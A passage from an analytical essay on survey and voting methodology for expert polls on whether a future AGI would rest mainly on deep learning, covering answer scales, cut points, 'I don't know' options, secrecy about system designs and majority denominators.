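| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| Theory of algorithmic complexity | 20.7% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian networks | 2.6% |

In the table, 39.6 percent of respondents ticked artificial neural networks as one of the main contributors to human-level AI. Deep learning was not on the list, and this option, the nearest to it, also covers networks with few layers. The percentages add up to about 474, so the average respondent ticked between four and five options. The 60.4 percent who left the box empty may include people who expected networks to play a smaller part.

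The list also splits deep learning across several options. Deep learning's successes since 2012 have come from combining neural networks, large datasets and faster hardware. A respondent who ticked only datasets and hardware foresaw much of this but is not counted in the 39.6 percent. The table does not show how many people ticked at least one of the three. That share could range from 39.6 percent, if the answers overlapped as much as possible, to twice that, if they overlapped as little as possible.

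For the same reason, readers cannot tell from the results how many respondents expected a hybrid. The share who ticked both neural networks and logic-based systems could be anything from zero to 21.3 percent. A pollster can solve this by publishing the combinations of ticks as well as the totals. In a classification poll, a checklist could record quite precisely which methods the finished system contains, but not which of them the system rests on.

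One option seems to have misled respondents. About 30 people (17.8 percent) ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". But when asked in the next question for the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of such a machine, only seven of all respondents ticked "never". At least 23 of the 30 therefore gave a year or left the question blank. Some may have understood the option to mean that no *single* method would be enough.

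Müller and Bostrom included the item because they wanted respondents to think about what such a machine would require before giving dates, and to see whether people who favoured particular approaches expected it sooner or later. They found no relevant correlations. They did not design the item to measure support for deep learning. They called the options "an eclectic mix" and said the particular choices were not of much significance.

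### What "mostly" means

An ordered scale, which might run "entirely", "mostly", "partly" and "not at all", lets experts state how far they think a future AI system will rest on deep learning. It distinguishes an expert who expects a large symbolic program containing a small neural network from one who expects a large network with a small symbolic part, though both might answer "no" when asked whether the system will be pure deep learning.

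The weakness of such a scale is that people interpret its words differently. When survey researchers ask people who chose the same vague phrase, such as "very often", to give a number instead, the numbers vary widely. Similarly, some people take "mostly" to mean anything above half, while others would hesitate to use it for 55 percent. Müller and Bostrom had a similar problem with "most human professions" in their definition. They later thought that they should perhaps have specified what they meant by "most", and whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people have. One expert also wrote to say that they could not tell what a "typical human" is.

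Experts who agree on how much a system relies on deep learning may still classify it differently if they disagree about where "mostly" begins. Suppose they all agree that a system is 65 percent deep learning by some measure, but their thresholds for "mostly" are spread evenly between 50 and 80 percent. Half of such experts will answer "mostly" and half will answer "partly". A seven-member panel of these experts that decides by majority is then equally likely to reach either verdict. If the system were 75 percent deep learning, five in six experts would answer "mostly", and at 55 percent, one in six would.

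A pollster can replace verbal categories with ranges, such as "more than half" or "between a quarter and a half". This fixes the size of each category but makes it more important to specify what is being measured, because an expert cannot say whether deep learning makes up more than half of a system without knowing whether to count code, computation or something else.

Examples can also fix the meaning of the answer categories. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an ongoing survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, used a scale of this kind for AI's future effect on society. It compared each level to past technologies: credit cards and social media for the technology of a decade, electricity and automobiles for that of a century, and agriculture and the wheel for that of a millennium. A poll on deep learning could do the same with familiar systems,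 counting AlphaGeometry as "partly" and a chatbot without tools as "entirely", and leave experts to place the new system by comparison. The organisers would then decide the hard cases publicly before the vote. Examples do not remove all judgement, however. Murphy and colleagues said in advance that they would never settle the question about AI's effect on society, because it was inherently subjective.

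### The cut point

A scale of four degrees does not produce a yes or a no by itself. Somebody has to choose a cut point, the place on the scale from which answers count as "yes". Suppose seven experts classify the first AGI as follows:

- one says that it is entirely deep learning;
- three say mostly;
- two say partly;
- one says not at all.

The same seven answers can give very different results.

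| Answers that count as "yes" | "Yes" votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely | 1 of 7 | 14% |
| Entirely or mostly | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| Entirely, mostly or partly | 6 of 7 | 86% |

Even a forecaster who expected exactly these answers would need to know which of them count as "yes" before entering a probability. If only "entirely" counts, the majority vote is "no". If "mostly" also counts, the vote is a narrow "yes", and if "partly" counts too, it is a clear "yes". For Barnett's phrase "based on deep learning", "mostly" is the most natural cutoff, since it matches the claim that deep learning is the main part of the system. But "based on" can also describe a system that could not work without deep learning, and many experts would say this of a system they had marked "partly".

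The median category summarizes the experts' answers without a cut point and gives more detail than a "yes". When the seven answers are ordered from "entirely" to "not at all", the median is the fourth, "mostly". But if the question must end in yes or no, somebody still has to decide whether "mostly" is enough. With an odd number of answers, the verdict is then always the same as that of a majority vote with the same cut point, because the median reaches the cut point exactly when more than half of the answers do. With an even number, the median can fall between two categories. If an eighth expert answered "partly", the fourth answer would be "mostly" and the fifth "partly", and the rules would have to specify which one counts.

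The median is also no more stable than the majority vote. If one expert moves from "mostly" to "partly", the median becomes "partly". But extreme answers do not affect it, so the result would stay the same if both experts who said "partly" switched to "not at all".

An average uses all the answers, but the pollster must first assign a number to each category. If "entirely" is worth 100, "mostly" 75, "partly" 25 and "not at all" 0, the average is 375/7, or about 54. If "mostly" is instead worth 60 and "partly" 30, the average is 340/7, or about 49. Under a rule that requires an average above 50, the result is "yes" with the first set of numbers and "no" with the second, and the experts' answers give no reason to prefer either set.

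Pollsters can also build the cut point into a statement that experts accept or reject. The panel of Murphy and colleagues forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The organisers will count the assistance as "substantial" if a majority of five mathematicians agree that the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Their question about drug discovery has a much lower threshold, requiring only that a company's report mention at least one significant use of AI techniques. If the staff cannot settle a case with confidence, a majority of at least five outside experts decides whether the use was significant.

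The mathematicians' statement is more precise than the word "substantial", but it combines three conditions, so it can lack a majority even when most of the mathematicians accept each condition. Suppose that one of five mathematicians doubts only that the AI's part was original, another only that it was important, and a third only that it was necessary, while the other two accept all three conditions. Four of the five then accept each condition, but only two can agree with the whole statement, so the assistance does not count as "substantial".

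Its last condition is a removal test, and a poll about deep learning could use the same test: "This system could probably not have been built without deep learning." Experts would find that easier to judge than a percentage. But the statement can be true of several parts of a system. As published, AlphaGeometry needs its network to propose points and its engine to derive the proof. An expert who accepted the statement for deep learning would also have to accept it for symbolic methods, so it establishes that deep learning was necessary, but not that it was the main part.

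### Missing categories

A scale can also distort the result by leaving out an answer. Murphy and colleagues gave their panel three descriptions of AI in 2030, for slow, moderate and rapid progress. The institute plans to have the panel vote at the end of 2030 on which description fits best, and the panellists predicted what percentage would choose each one. On average, they expected 23 percent to choose rapid progress and 28 percent slow progress, which leaves 49 percent for moderate progress.

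No option described less progress than the slow scenario, which already included a good deal. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours. It can write a three-minute song as good as one from a major record label. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people and occasionally with guidance.

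Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the survey's slow scenario came close to AGI, or even reached it. Bouchard would have made stagnation or modest improvement the lowest option. The concern is that respondents may anchor on an ambitious lowest option, treating it as the floor and raising their own expectations. Bouchard also noted that the Metaculus forecast for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032, after the date of the slow scenario. The comparison is rough because the Metaculus question includes many requirements that the scenario does not.

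One of the report's authors replied that respondents were to choose the *best-matching* scenario, so slow would still be the best match if AI fell short of it, and that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. The author added that more scenarios would have lengthened a demanding survey, which can make answers worse, and that other questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Some panellists thought the slow scenario had already been reached. Bouchard answered that the words "best matching" do not prevent anchoring, and that only a second version of the question, with different options, could show how strong the effect was.

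The author is right that everyone had an option to choose, and Bouchard is right that this does not rule out anchoring. Even without anchoring, the answers lose information, because a vote for "slow" in 2030 could come from someone who sees steady but limited progress or from someone who sees none, and the result will not distinguish them. The slow scenario has also been read both as nearly AGI and as already achieved, which shows that a long description does not guarantee a shared understanding. Length is also a problem in itself. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, noted that the question filled three and a half pages, mostly with the scenarios, and did not end with a reminder of what respondents were being asked.

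In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the rapid scenario would arrive. A question about dates does not need a lowest scenario, because a respondent who expects little progress can give a late date.

In a poll on deep learning, the effect of omitting an answer category depends on which one is missing. If the list given to the seven experts lacks "not at all", the expert who wanted it must choose "partly" as the closest match. With the cut at "partly", the number of "yes" votes then rises from six to seven, while with the cut at "mostly" it stays at four. If "mostly" is missing instead, the three experts who wanted it must choose between "entirely" and "partly". With the cut at "entirely", the number of "yes" votes could be anything from one to four, and the verdict would depend on which answer these three choose. They could also choose "I don't know" if it were offered,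 but that category would then mix people who know the answer and cannot express it with people who do not know.

### Where deep learning ends

All these scales assume that experts agree on what deep learning is, even if they disagree about how much of it a system contains. Interviews with 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020 suggest that they may not agree. The experts came from machine learning and other parts of computer science, cognitive psychology, philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience and engineering. The interviewer asked them what limited deep learning as a route to human-level AI, defined as a system that performs like average adults on tests of the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks.

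The interviews produced a list of 40 limitations. Much of the disagreement concerned five topics:

- whether networks form abstract concepts;
- whether their ability to handle new cases is grounds for optimism;
- whether they can build models of cause and effect;
- whether long-term planning will emerge from training in complex environments;
- whether a system must learn by acting in the real world, and whether deep learning can support this.

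Pessimists tended to take a missing ability as a sign that an essential insight was missing, perhaps one that would require a new kind of method. Optimists thought that researchers could achieve the ability within deep learning, or that human-level AI did not need it. If researchers later add the ability with a new type of network module, the optimist will call the result improved deep learning, while the pessimist can call it the new method she had said was necessary. In a classification poll, the optimist may then answer "entirely" and the pessimist "partly" about the same module.

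The interviewees also disagreed significantly about the definition of deep learning, and the study warned that the term might soon cover algorithms other than those they had discussed. The interviews do not show how common each view was, because the researcher chose the experts for variety rather than as a representative sample. The interviews also predate most of today's language models, so the list of limitations is a poor guide to what current systems can do. But the newer models do not resolve the disagreement over which algorithms count as deep learning.

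The study's definition of deep learning required many-layered networks and "end-to-end" training, in which a correction to the final output can pass back through every step of the system. AlphaGeometry's network fits this definition, but the whole system does not, because such corrections cannot pass through the hand-written rules of its symbolic engine. An expert who applied the definition to the whole system would answer "no", while one who asked only whether it contains such a network would answer "yes". Pollsters therefore have to define deep learning on the ballot and specify whether the definition applies to the complete system or to its parts.

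## What the "I don't know" option does

A clear definition of deep learning does not help an expert who has no idea how the system in question works inside. A pollster can offer her an "I don't know" option or make her choose between the other answers. Survey researchers have argued for decades about which is better, mostly with evidence from surveys of the general public.

### Two explanations for "I don't know"

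In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many survey respondents have no opinion on the subject and answer more or less at random. If he is right, an "I don't know" option improves a poll because these people don't have to invent an opinion. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, quote a participant in their experiment who answered "don't know" to a question about the American estate tax and, a few pages later, was asked it again without that option. The participant complained to the researchers that the second answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

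Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser studied the "I don't know" option in the 1970s with split-ballot experiments, which give randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. They found many "floaters", who say "I don't know" when the question offers it and otherwise give an opinion. They did not claim to know why people float, and called the understanding of floaters "rudimentary".

The psychologist Jon Krosnick had a less flattering explanation, that "I don't know" lets respondents skip the work of forming an opinion. That work involves interpreting the question, recalling what they know and weighing it up. Many respondents do no more of it than they must, which Krosnick calls *satisficing*. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), by a team that Krosnick led and that included Holbrook, Berent and Presser, reported nine experiments from three household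 surveys. The option appealed most to people with little education and to people who put little effort into the survey. If it had been keeping out random guesses, leaving it out should have made answers less consistent over time, but it did not.

In two telephone surveys around Akron, Ohio, McClendon and Alwin (1993, *No-Opinion Filters and Attitude Measurement Reliability*) compared ordinary questions with filtered ones, which invite people without an opinion to say so. The filtered questions did not produce more reliable answers. Many survey organisations now leave out the "I don't know" option, since it seems to reduce the number of people who give an opinion without improving the remaining answers.

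The two explanations predict different results. Suppose a pollster asks 100 AI researchers whether a new system rests mainly on deep learning. When "I don't know" is an option, 45 say yes, 15 say no and 40 say they don't know, so 75 percent of those who take a position say yes. The table shows what could happen if the same people had to choose between yes and no.

| What the 40 do without the option | Yes | No |
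|---|---|---|
| They guess at random, as Converse would expect | 65 | 35 |
| They give opinions they already had, which divide like those of the other 60 | 75 | 25 |
| They all assume that any new AI system is deep learning | 85 | 15 |

The last row describes people who have no real opinion and answer by a rule of thumb rather than at random. This is probably the most common case among AI researchers. Most of the leading AI systems of the past decade are deep neural networks, so researchers who know nothing about a new one all have the same obvious guess. Without the "I don't know" option, the poll would then show more agreement than there was among the informed researchers.

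### A newer test with online respondents

Elkjær and Wlezien repeated the comparison online in the United States with 4,810 people and eight policy questions. A random half of the participants saw a "don't know" option, and everyone could skip a question. Without the option, participants skipped 10 times out of 19,240. With it, they skipped or answered "don't know" 2,868 times, or 15 percent of the time. The share was 38.5 percent for the estate tax, 20 percent for a cut in capital gains tax, and about 6 to 13 percent for the other topics, which included abortion and the minimum wage.

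Offering the option reduced average support for the policies from 67.3 to 58.8 percent of all participants, and a majority disappeared on three of the eight questions. Among participants who took a position, however, the balance between support and opposition moved by only about one percentage point on average, which could be chance. The option's effect on a majority therefore depends heavily on whether the total includes the people who chose it.

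The experiment partly supports both explanations. Participants who had the option and still gave an opinion felt surer of it than participants without the option, especially on the estate tax. That fits Converse, because the people with the weakest opinions could answer "I don't know" instead. Elkjær and Wlezien also tested participants' political knowledge with five factual questions. Among those who got at most one right, opinion on the estate tax was split almost evenly without the option. With the option, only 39 percent of those who took a position wanted to keep the tax. On five of the eight topics, this group's answers shifted in the direction expected if people without the option guess at random, though not all of these shifts were statistically reliable. The best-informed participants used the option too, but on those five topics it hardly changed the balance of their opinions, as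 Krosnick would expect.

In an advance poll on deep learning, AI researchers probably resemble the best-informed participants, since they have thought about the subject for years. But a researcher in a classification poll may know a great deal about neural networks and nothing about the system she has to classify, which makes her more like a voter who follows politics but has never read about the estate tax.

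### What an AI researcher may mean by it

Suppose that five researchers all tick "I don't know" when a pollster asks whether a company's new AGI rests mainly on deep learning. They could have five different reasons:

- Alice would need to see the system's design, which the company has not published.
- Bogdan works on robot hands and has not followed the debate.
- Chen has read a full description, but thinks that "mainly" has no clear meaning for a system of this kind.
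- Dana works for the company and has signed a confidentiality agreement.
- Emeka knows the design, accepts the question and finds the arguments for yes and no equally strong.

A poll with a single "I don't know" box would report that all five experts didn't know, but only Alice and Bogdan lack knowledge in the ordinary sense. If the company published the design, that would solve only Alice's problem. More research wouldn't change Chen's answer, and Dana could settle the factual side of the question immediately. Emeka's answer is a judgement about the system, and it is valuable because it shows that an informed person considers the case borderline.

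In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) separated some of these reasons. They ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in May and June 2022 among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), who work on getting computers to handle human language. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 had at least two recent publications at the field's main venues. The published results cover only these 327, about 5 percent of all researchers who met that standard.

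Respondents saw a statement and chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". The survey had no neutral midpoint, because the organisers wanted people to work out where they stood. Anyone with even a slight preference was to choose one of the "weakly" answers. People who could not place themselves on either side had three other options:

- "Insufficiently informed on the issue" was for those who did not understand the statement or its subject well enough to form an opinion.
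- "Question is ill-posed" was for those who rejected the choice between agreeing and disagreeing, or thought the statement had no coherent meaning.
- "Prefer not to say" was for those who were uncomfortable giving any of the other answers.

These options would separate Chen from Alice and Bogdan, but not Alice from Bogdan, since both would have to tick "insufficiently informed". Dana would probably choose "prefer not to say", which would also cover someone who feared an argument with colleagues. No option suits Emeka, who understands the question and leans neither way.

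The three options together received less than 20 percent of the answers to every statement, and less than 10 percent for three-quarters of them. The most common was "insufficiently informed". Many respondents chose it when asked whether funding and jobs in the field would collapse within 10 or 30 years, and when asked whether most work in a particular area, such as explainable models, was "on the wrong track". Respondents therefore used the same option for questions about the distant future, on which hardly anyone can be well informed, and for questions outside their own field, which specialists know more about.

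The organisers deliberately left "understand" undefined in their statements about whether language models can understand language. Many respondents commented that this made the statements harder to answer, but only 3 to 5 percent chose "ill-posed" for any of them. A small number of "ill-posed" answers in a poll on deep learning would therefore be weak evidence that the experts found the wording clear.

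### Scaling and linguistic structure in the Metasurvey

Two of the Metasurvey's statements are close to the dispute over deep learning. The first was that "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" will be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. The Metasurvey told respondents to assume all the computing power and data that could exist this century, which largely kept them from confusing a shortage of data with a limit of the method. The second was that explicit representations of language structure, based on linguistic theory, will be necessary to solve some important problems. Of those who took a side, 17 percent agreed with the statement about scaling and 50 percent with the one about linguistic structure.

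These percentages leave out everyone who chose one of the three other options. That group gave fewer than 20 percent of the answers, too few to produce majority support for scaling whatever their opinions were. If the group made up a full 20 percent, the 17 percent who agreed about scaling would be 0.17 × 80, or about 14 percent, of everyone who answered. If everyone in the group agreed as well, the total would be only about 34 percent.

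The result on linguistic structure is much less certain. The same calculation gives 40 percent who agreed, 40 percent who disagreed and 20 percent who took no side, so the true share in favour could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. In a close vote, even a few "I don't know" answers can make it unclear which side has more support.

To see which opinions went together, Michael and colleagues instead scored all three options halfway between "weakly disagree" and "weakly agree". They acknowledged that these answers may not lie between agreement and disagreement, and found that leaving them out gave nearly identical correlations. This check was sensible because a midpoint score counts people who reject the question as undecided about it.

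Respondents also predicted how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. On average they expected 47 percent to agree with the statement about scaling, almost three times the actual 17 percent. This gives some reason to worry about a poll without an "I don't know" option, because a researcher with no information about a system may try to give the answer most of her field would give, and she can be badly wrong about that answer.

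Michael and colleagues also suspected that some answers express loyalty to a known camp as well as belief. Someone who has argued for years that networks need symbolic rules could vote "no" on a system whose design she has never seen, and a longtime opponent could vote "yes" with just as little evidence. Neither would be guessing at random, and both might feel confident. An "I don't know" option does not prevent this, because people who answer out of loyalty don't want to choose it.

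### How other expert polls handled uncertainty

In Field's survey, unsure respondents could choose the neutral midpoint. On the statement that some AI systems may have a welfare that people should care about, 57 percent agreed, 21 percent disagreed and 22 percent were neutral. These shares add up to 100 percent, so they include anyone who answered without knowing what to think, most likely in the neutral group.

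A neutral answer is also ambiguous. It can come from a person who has weighed the arguments and found them balanced, or from one who has never thought about them. Research on public opinion suggests that people who feel they ought to have a view sometimes choose the midpoint to avoid admitting that they have none. AI experts may feel this pressure strongly when they are surveyed because of their expertise. An expert could find it embarrassing, for example, to answer "I don't know" to Field's claim that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI.

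Some organisers explicitly offer "I don't know" as an answer. In autumn 2023, Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, asked experts and analysts how likely it was that there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that somebody had achieved AGI. Of the 231 people who answered this part of the survey, 49 percent called it somewhat or very unlikely and 45 percent somewhat or very likely. Only 6 percent, or about 14 people, said they didn't know. When asked whether AGI could one day threaten humanity's existence, 48 percent said it was likely, 47 percent said it was unlikely and 5 percent said they didn't know.

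Nobody knows what scientists will agree on in 2040, so the 6 percent who answered "I don't know" cannot be the only respondents who lacked that knowledge. The other 94 percent must have understood "likely" and "unlikely" as asking which way they leaned. Advance polls usually work this way, which is why few people need the "I don't know" option in them. In a classification poll, which asks about an existing object, "I don't know" is a more natural answer because somebody else does know.

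Sceptics made up 49 percent of all 231 people, just short of a majority. Excluding the 6 percent who answered "I don't know" raises their share to 52 percent. Another 97 people answered at least one question elsewhere in the survey but are not among the 231. Some of them may have skipped the AGI questions because they had no opinion, and others because they were short of time.

Skipping was far more common in a survey that asked for numbers. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers in 2019 when machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. Each respondent had to give three probabilities or three dates. Of the 524 people who responded, 214 (41 percent) did not answer the forecasting questions, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. In Elkjær and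 Wlezien's experiment, people who had no "don't know" option skipped only 0.05 percent of questions.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because choosing "support" or "oppose" takes a second while estimating three probabilities takes thought, and online panel participants are used to finishing questionnaires. But together they show that pollsters cannot rely on blank answers to identify people without an opinion, because almost nobody skips an easy question and many people skip a demanding one for reasons the blank does not reveal.

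### When the design is secret

Companies have become reluctant to publish how their leading AI systems work. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described the model as a transformer trained to predict the next word or piece of a word, then adjusted using human feedback. It withheld the model's size, architectural details, training data and training compute, citing competition and safety.

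Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on such disclosures in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the researchers changed some criteria and added companies. Scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, so the number of experts who have to answer "I don't know" about the first AGI may depend heavily on which company builds it. A low score does not prove that outsiders could not classify a system, because the index also covers matters unrelated to whether a model is deep learning, such as how people use it.

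How much secrecy matters depends on the claim experts have to judge. OpenAI's short description of GPT-4 established that deep learning was part of the system, but didn't rule out that other methods were important too. To say whether deep learning is the *main* part of an AGI, an expert needs to know what the other parts are and what the system can do without them. A company could truthfully announce "a large neural network with a new reasoning component" and leave outsiders unable to tell whether the component was a minor addition or the reason the system worked.

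Secrecy can also give the least careful experts the most influence. Suppose that an organiser invites 20 researchers to classify such a system:

- Four work for the company and know the design, but their contracts forbid them to discuss it, so they decline to take a position.
- Six have studied everything the company has published, noticed how much is missing and answer "I don't know".
- Ten have read only the launch announcement. Eight of them say yes and two say no.

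The organiser can report that 80 percent of those who took a position classified the system as deep learning. But all ten people who took a position know less than the ten who did not. Removing the "I don't know" option would not solve the problem, because it would push the six careful outsiders into guessing and the four insiders would probably leave the poll.

In the public opinion experiment by Elkjær and Wlezien, people who knew little about politics chose "don't know" about twice as often as people who knew a lot. The opposite may be true in a poll about a secret system, because a specialist knows what information she would need to answer. A pollster who assumes that "I don't know" filters out the least informed could therefore remove the best judges. No one has yet tested this with AI researchers, but a pollster could easily do so by adding a few factual questions about what the company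 has published.

Insiders who do answer may be biased. They may own shares in a company that could benefit from one of the two verdicts. The company might want to advertise its AGI as going beyond deep learning, or to reassure customers that the system is a familiar kind of network. Even an honest employee may describe the design in her company's terms. An organiser who excludes insiders avoids this bias but loses the people with direct knowledge.

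### Asking for the reason

The easiest improvement is to let people say why they don't know. The Metasurvey's three options would need changes for a classification poll, because "insufficiently informed" would combine the two reasons that matter most. The five researchers from the earlier example would each need a separate answer, and each answer calls for a different response from the organiser.

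| Answer | What the organiser can do |
|---|---|
| The published information is not enough | Ask the developer for access, or postpone the vote |
| The subject is outside my field | Invite a different expert |
| The question has no clear meaning for this system | Reword the question and ask again |
| I have relevant knowledge but may not use it | Ask the developer to lift the restriction |
| I know the design, and it is a borderline case | Report this as a finding about the system |

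Asking for a reason also helps with Krosnick's concern, because "I don't know" is less attractive to people who want to save effort if they then have to explain it. Michael and colleagues invited explanations from people who chose "ill-posed" or "prefer not to say", but their instructions didn't ask for one from people who chose "insufficiently informed", the most common of the three. A classification poll should ask for an explanation of that answer above all. The explanation should be short and easy to give, or some experts will invent an opinion to avoid the extra question.

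A list of reasons for answering "I don't know" does not settle how the organiser should count those answers, but it can prevent the obvious mistake of treating an expert who considers the case borderline as if she had nothing to contribute.

### Asking for a probability

An expert who cannot say yes or no can often still give a probability. Alice has not seen the new system's design, but she knows that most comparable systems are deep neural networks and that the company has hired mainly neural-network researchers. She might put the probability that the system is mainly deep learning at 90 percent. That answer is more informative than "I don't know" and doesn't force her to claim knowledge she lacks.

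But such probabilities are easy to misread when several experts give them. Suppose that 19 outsiders all say 90 percent because of the same track record, and a twentieth expert, who has inspected the system, says 20 percent. The average is 86.5 percent and the median is 90 percent, even though the 19 outsiders rely on the same evidence and only the twentieth expert has direct evidence. The organiser would need to ask what each estimate was based on, which again means asking for reasons.

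A single number also mixes uncertainty about the system with uncertainty about what the words mean. Alice's 90 percent mostly reflects her uncertainty about what the company has built. Emeka knows what it has built but might say 50 percent because he can't decide whether it counts as "mainly" deep learning. A third person may say 50 percent because she has no idea. Two questions would separate these cases. One could ask for the probability that the network does most of the solving on new problems, and the other whether such a system would count as resting on deep learning.

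In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, many researchers did not answer the forecasting questions, so a poll that accepts only probabilities may lose people who would have answered yes or no. The form of the question also mattered, as in the AI Impacts surveys. Timelines were 57 percent shorter when respondents had to supply dates instead of probabilities. A classification poll doesn't ask for dates, so it can't have this effect, but the form of its question could affect the answers in other ways. An organiser could check by asking half of the experts for the probability that the system is mainly deep learning and the other half for the probability that it is not. If the experts are consistent, the two averages should add up to about 100 percent.

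A less demanding alternative is to keep yes, no and "I don't know", and add a follow-up question. Experts who answer yes or no say how sure they are, as Elkjær and Wlezien asked their participants to do, and experts who answer "I don't know" say which way they lean. The organiser can then publish the firm answers and the leanings separately. If both favour the same side, the "I don't know" answers matter little. If the informed experts say "no" and everyone else leans towards "yes", readers can see that the apparent majority depends on guesses.

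### Briefing the experts first

Unlike reasons or probabilities, a technical briefing can give experts new information about the system. Before the vote, all experts would receive the same description of the system's parts, how its developers trained each one, and how removing one affects the system's performance. Alice could then answer, and so could Bogdan if the briefing was clear enough. Chen and Emeka would be in the same position as before, because they did not lack facts.

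The developer has to supply most of these facts, and may refuse or present them selectively. Independent engineers could instead inspect the system and write the briefing. The experts would read it under a confidentiality agreement and publish only their votes. This would protect the developer's secrets, but outsiders could not check the briefing's accuracy, so they would have to trust both the inspectors and the panel.

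Even an accurate briefing can influence the vote. One author might describe a system as "a neural network that calls a logic program when it needs one", and another might call the same system "a logic program that uses a neural network for suggestions". Field's survey gave each participant one of four texts at random and asked them to rate the same statements before and after reading. Three texts warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a news article that served as a baseline. An organiser could test two versions of a briefing in the same way, ideally on researchers outside the panel, because a panel of seven is too small to divide into groups.

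Evidence from public opinion suggests that briefings would reduce "I don't know" answers but not eliminate them. Offering the "I don't know" option raised non-answers by more than 20 percentage points among the participants who knew least about politics and by about 10 points among those who knew most. But these were different people, and briefing someone may not make her respond like someone who was already well informed. A briefing could even make an expert less certain, if she had assumed that the system was one large network and then learned how many other parts it has.

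## How majority rules count "I don't know" and silence

Even after a good briefing, some experts will answer "I don't know", and others will never reply to the invitation. An organiser who wants a verdict has to decide whether to count these people in the *denominator*, the group in which "yes" needs a majority. This choice can change the verdict even if no expert changes their answer.

Parliaments have the same problem with members who abstain or stay away. *Absolute Voting Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) gives the example of the US Senate's vote on the Twelfth Amendment. The Constitution requires "two thirds of both Houses" to propose an amendment. Of the 34 senators, 22 voted in favour and ten against, and the record shows no vote for the other two. Two-thirds of the 32 who voted is 21.3, so 22 votes were enough. Two-thirds of all 34 is 22.7, so by that count the amendment was one vote short.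 The Senate treated it as passed, and it became part of the Constitution.

### One poll under five rules

Suppose a laboratory has presented an AGI, and an organiser asks ten experts whether it rests mainly on deep learning. Three say yes, one says no, three answer "I don't know" and three never reply. The poll has four *substantive* answers (those that take a position), seven replies and ten invitations.

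| Rule | Support for "yes" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of substantive answers | 3 of 4 (75%) | Yes |
| Majority of all replies | 3 of 7 (43%) | No majority |
| Majority of all invited | 3 of 10 (30%) | No majority |
| Plurality (the most common reply wins) | 3, against 3 for "I don't know" | Tie |
| Majority of substantive answers, if there are at least five | 3 of 4, but one answer too few | No verdict |

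"A majority of experts" could mean a majority of those who gave a substantive answer, of those who replied or of those invited. Alabama's constitution has the same ambiguity. It requires "a majority of each house" to vote for a bill, and Vermeule quotes a state judge who found three possible readings. The state's House of Representatives has 105 members. If 53 attend, a bill could need 53 votes (a majority of all members) or 27 (a majority of those present). If it needs only a majority of those voting, it could pass by ten votes to five while the other 38 abstain.

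Requiring a larger majority is a poor substitute for choosing the right denominator. In the ten-person poll, "yes" has at least two-thirds of the substantive answers but not a majority of all replies. Vermeule makes the same point with a 100-member parliament in which 40 vote for a proposal, 20 vote against it and 40 don't vote. The proposal has two-thirds of the votes cast but is 11 votes short of a majority of the members.

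A weakness of requiring a majority of replies is that the result can depend on whether experts with no opinion answer "I don't know" or don't reply at all. If two of the three experts who answered "I don't know" had ignored the invitation instead, "yes" would have three of five replies and would win, even though nobody's view of the system would be different.

Under plurality, one more "I don't know" would make "I don't know" the winning answer, and the organiser would need a rule for handling that result. If "I don't know" can't win, plurality in a yes-or-no poll gives the same result as a majority of the yes and no answers.

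In *Majorities with a quorum*, Laruelle and Valenciano (2010) describe another possible denominator, which includes everyone except those who attend and abstain. They had not found it used in any parliament. In a poll, silence would count against "yes", but "I don't know" would not. "Yes" again has three of seven, because the poll happens to have as many silent experts as "I don't know" answers. The idea makes some sense in a parliament, where members can abstain to show that they are indifferent. It would suit a poll badly, because the experts whose views the organiser knows least about would count as opponents.

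### Turning the question round

If the ballot had instead asked whether the system rests mainly on something *other* than deep learning, the three experts who said yes would say no, and the one who said no would say yes, leaving aside evenly balanced systems. The other six would behave as before.

| Denominator | "Yes, mainly deep learning" | "Yes, mainly something else" |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive answers | 75% | 25% |
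| All replies | 43% | 14% |
| All invited | 30% | 10% |

If the denominator is substantive answers, both ballots lead to the conclusion that the system rests mainly on deep learning. If it is replies or invitations, neither version gets a majority. If a failed majority also counts as "no", the first ballot establishes that the system does not rest mainly on deep learning, and the second that it does not rest mainly on anything else. Whoever writes the question can then decide the result by choosing which side needs the majority.

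The organiser can prevent this by requiring a majority for "no" as well as for "yes" and declaring the question void if neither side has one. Both ballots then have the same result. This rule also distinguishes a poll in which most experts have concluded that the system is something else from one in which experts have reached no conclusion, whereas a default of "no" would treat both as "no". However, more polls end without an answer, and forecasters who spent years on the question would then get no score, even if the published answers lean clearly towards one side.

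People who write forecasting questions can easily overlook unsure experts. On the prediction market Manifold, a user asked how *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* would be resolved if some experts thought that a system would pass the relevant test and others weren't sure. The question's author explained that the answer would be yes if the author believed that a system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed, and no otherwise. This rule includes a clear default, but "a majority of industry experts" can still mean a majority of any of the three groups.

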